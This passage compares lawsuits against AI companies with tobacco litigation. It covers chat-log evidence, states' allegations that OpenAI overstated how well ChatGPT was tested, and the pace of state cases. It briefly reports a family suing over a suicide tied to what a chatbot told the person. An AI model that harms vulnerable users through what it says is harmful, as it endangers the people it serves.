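A family suing over a suicide has evidence that smokers lacked, because a chat log records what the chatbot told the person and when. There is no patient, medical bill or chat log to document the risk behind the demand to stop scaling. The break-ins have named victims, but the losses so far are small compared with the cost of treating lung cancer, and no state can claim costs like those Mississippi sought from tobacco companies.

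AI companies' public warnings may help plaintiffs less than they seem to. Smokers won after they proved that tobacco companies had hidden what they knew, and it is hard to accuse a company of concealment when it publicly warns that its product may be catastrophic. The states have a stronger argument when they say that OpenAI exaggerated how well it had tested ChatGPT.

State attorneys general now move faster than they did against tobacco. The main group of states sued Meta in October 2023 and settled in under three years. Florida's case against OpenAI would end in the spring of 2029 at that speed, or in December 2030 at the speed of the tobacco lawsuits. Doug Fiefia, the legislator behind Utah's failed bill, objected to a federal freeze on state rules that would last only as long as the Meta case. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption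 as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session.
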